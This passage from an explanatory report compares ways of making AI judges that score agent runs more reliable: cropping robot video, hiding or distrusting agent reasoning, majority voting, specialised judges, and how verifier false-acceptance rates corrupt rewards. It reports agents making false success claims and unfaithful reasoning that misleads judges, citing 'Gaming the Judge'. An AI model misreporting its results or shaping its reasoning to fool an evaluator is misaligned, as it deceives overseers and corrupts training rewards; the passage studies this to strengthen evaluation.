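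| Fresh judge of a robot's final images | Caught 70.2% and 80.9% of false claims | Needs images that show the result | *RUIBench* |
| Cropping robot video to the important area | Balanced accuracy up 2.3 points | Corrected 223 verdicts and spoiled 160 | Navasardyan and colleagues |
| Hiding the agent's reasoning | Removes its influence on the judge | Judges recognised up to about 13 points fewer real successes | *Gaming the Judge* |
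| Majority vote of three judges | About one point more accurate | Several times the cost | Sun and colleagues |

The rows cover different tasks and measures, so they don't form a ranking. Cropping helped most with wide shots of small objects, where the decisive detail takes up very little of the picture. Voting helps little on computer tasks because the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

Hiding an agent's commentary removes misleading claims, but the judge may then not understand why the agent clicked on something. A milder option is to warn the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning. In *Gaming the Judge*, a warning reduced the effect of unfaithful reasoning by about a third for GPT-4o and by more than half for two other models, but did not eliminate it. *StateAct*'s checker loses less by ignoring the commentary because it can inspect the machine directly.

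Training specialised judges has had mixed results. Sun and colleagues trained one that recognised 86.2% of failures and 85.0% of successes on their full set, at a small fraction of the cost of the best general models. For robots, all five specialised judges in *FailBench* scored below the general models they were built from, and two labelled almost everything a failure.

Which error matters more depends on how often the agent succeeds. If the agent succeeds 10% of the time, the Universal Verifier's error rates on the first set of recordings imply that 88% of the runs the verifier accepts are real successes. Its error rates on the second set imply 49%, about the same as for Claude Opus 4.8 in the earlier example. The verifier accepts 1% of failures in the first set and 8% in the second, and that increase is enough to make about half of the rewards wrong.

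A check of the final state also leaves out what the recording shows about how the agent worked. An agent that did everything right until it reached a login page would score zero, the same as an agent that never opened the shop's website. A developer who wants to train agents to do what the first one did right has to score the process as well, so the rater is again judging work that has not produced a result.
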